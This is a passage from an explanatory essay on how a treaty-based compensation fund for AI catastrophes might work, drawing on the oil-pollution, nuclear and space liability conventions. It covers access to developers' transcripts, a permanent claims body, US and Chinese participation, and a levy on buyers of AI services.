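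The experts would also need evidence held by developers. Anyone can collect a sample of oil from a public beach, but a model's transcripts are on a company's servers. A treaty could require developers to preserve the transcripts and let the fund assume that a model was involved if a company refused access. This would give companies a strong incentive to cooperate, though it would not help with a downloaded model.

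Boyle argues for a permanent body to handle mass claims, because the UN might not create another Compensation Commission in different circumstances. Such a body could have its experts and procedures ready before an AI catastrophe, but states would still have to agree on when it could pay.

### Whether the leading AI states would join

The United States and China both joined the space convention, but China is outside the nuclear conventions and the United States joined only the 1997 one. The United States is outside the 1992 oil treaties and relies on its own law, while China applies the 1992 Fund treaty only in Hong Kong. Tran thinks competition between the two countries would make an agreement on AI liability even harder to reach, because each would worry about slowing its own industry and could gain by leaving other countries to bear the risk.

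A treaty cannot bind states that stay out, as the Ukraine convention shows. But the 1992 Fund has grown to over 120 members without the United States, because it collects money from companies that receive oil in member states, wherever the oil or the ship comes from. An AI fund could likewise charge large buyers of AI services in its member states. A levy of 0.5 per cent on $100 billion of spending would raise $500 million a year, as much as the upper estimate for the first catastrophe bonds. Countries that mostly import AI would have a reason to join, because the fund would compensate their people.

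Companies that run freely available models on their own computers would escape a levy on services unless it also covered computing power. Buyers who paid the levy would probably ask why they should pay for a developer's mistakes. The 1992 Fund can tell oil companies that it will try to recover the money from the shipowner. An AI fund could likewise pay victims in Poland, Morocco and Kenya and then pursue the developers, but it would have to prove liability in an American or Chinese court like any other claimant.
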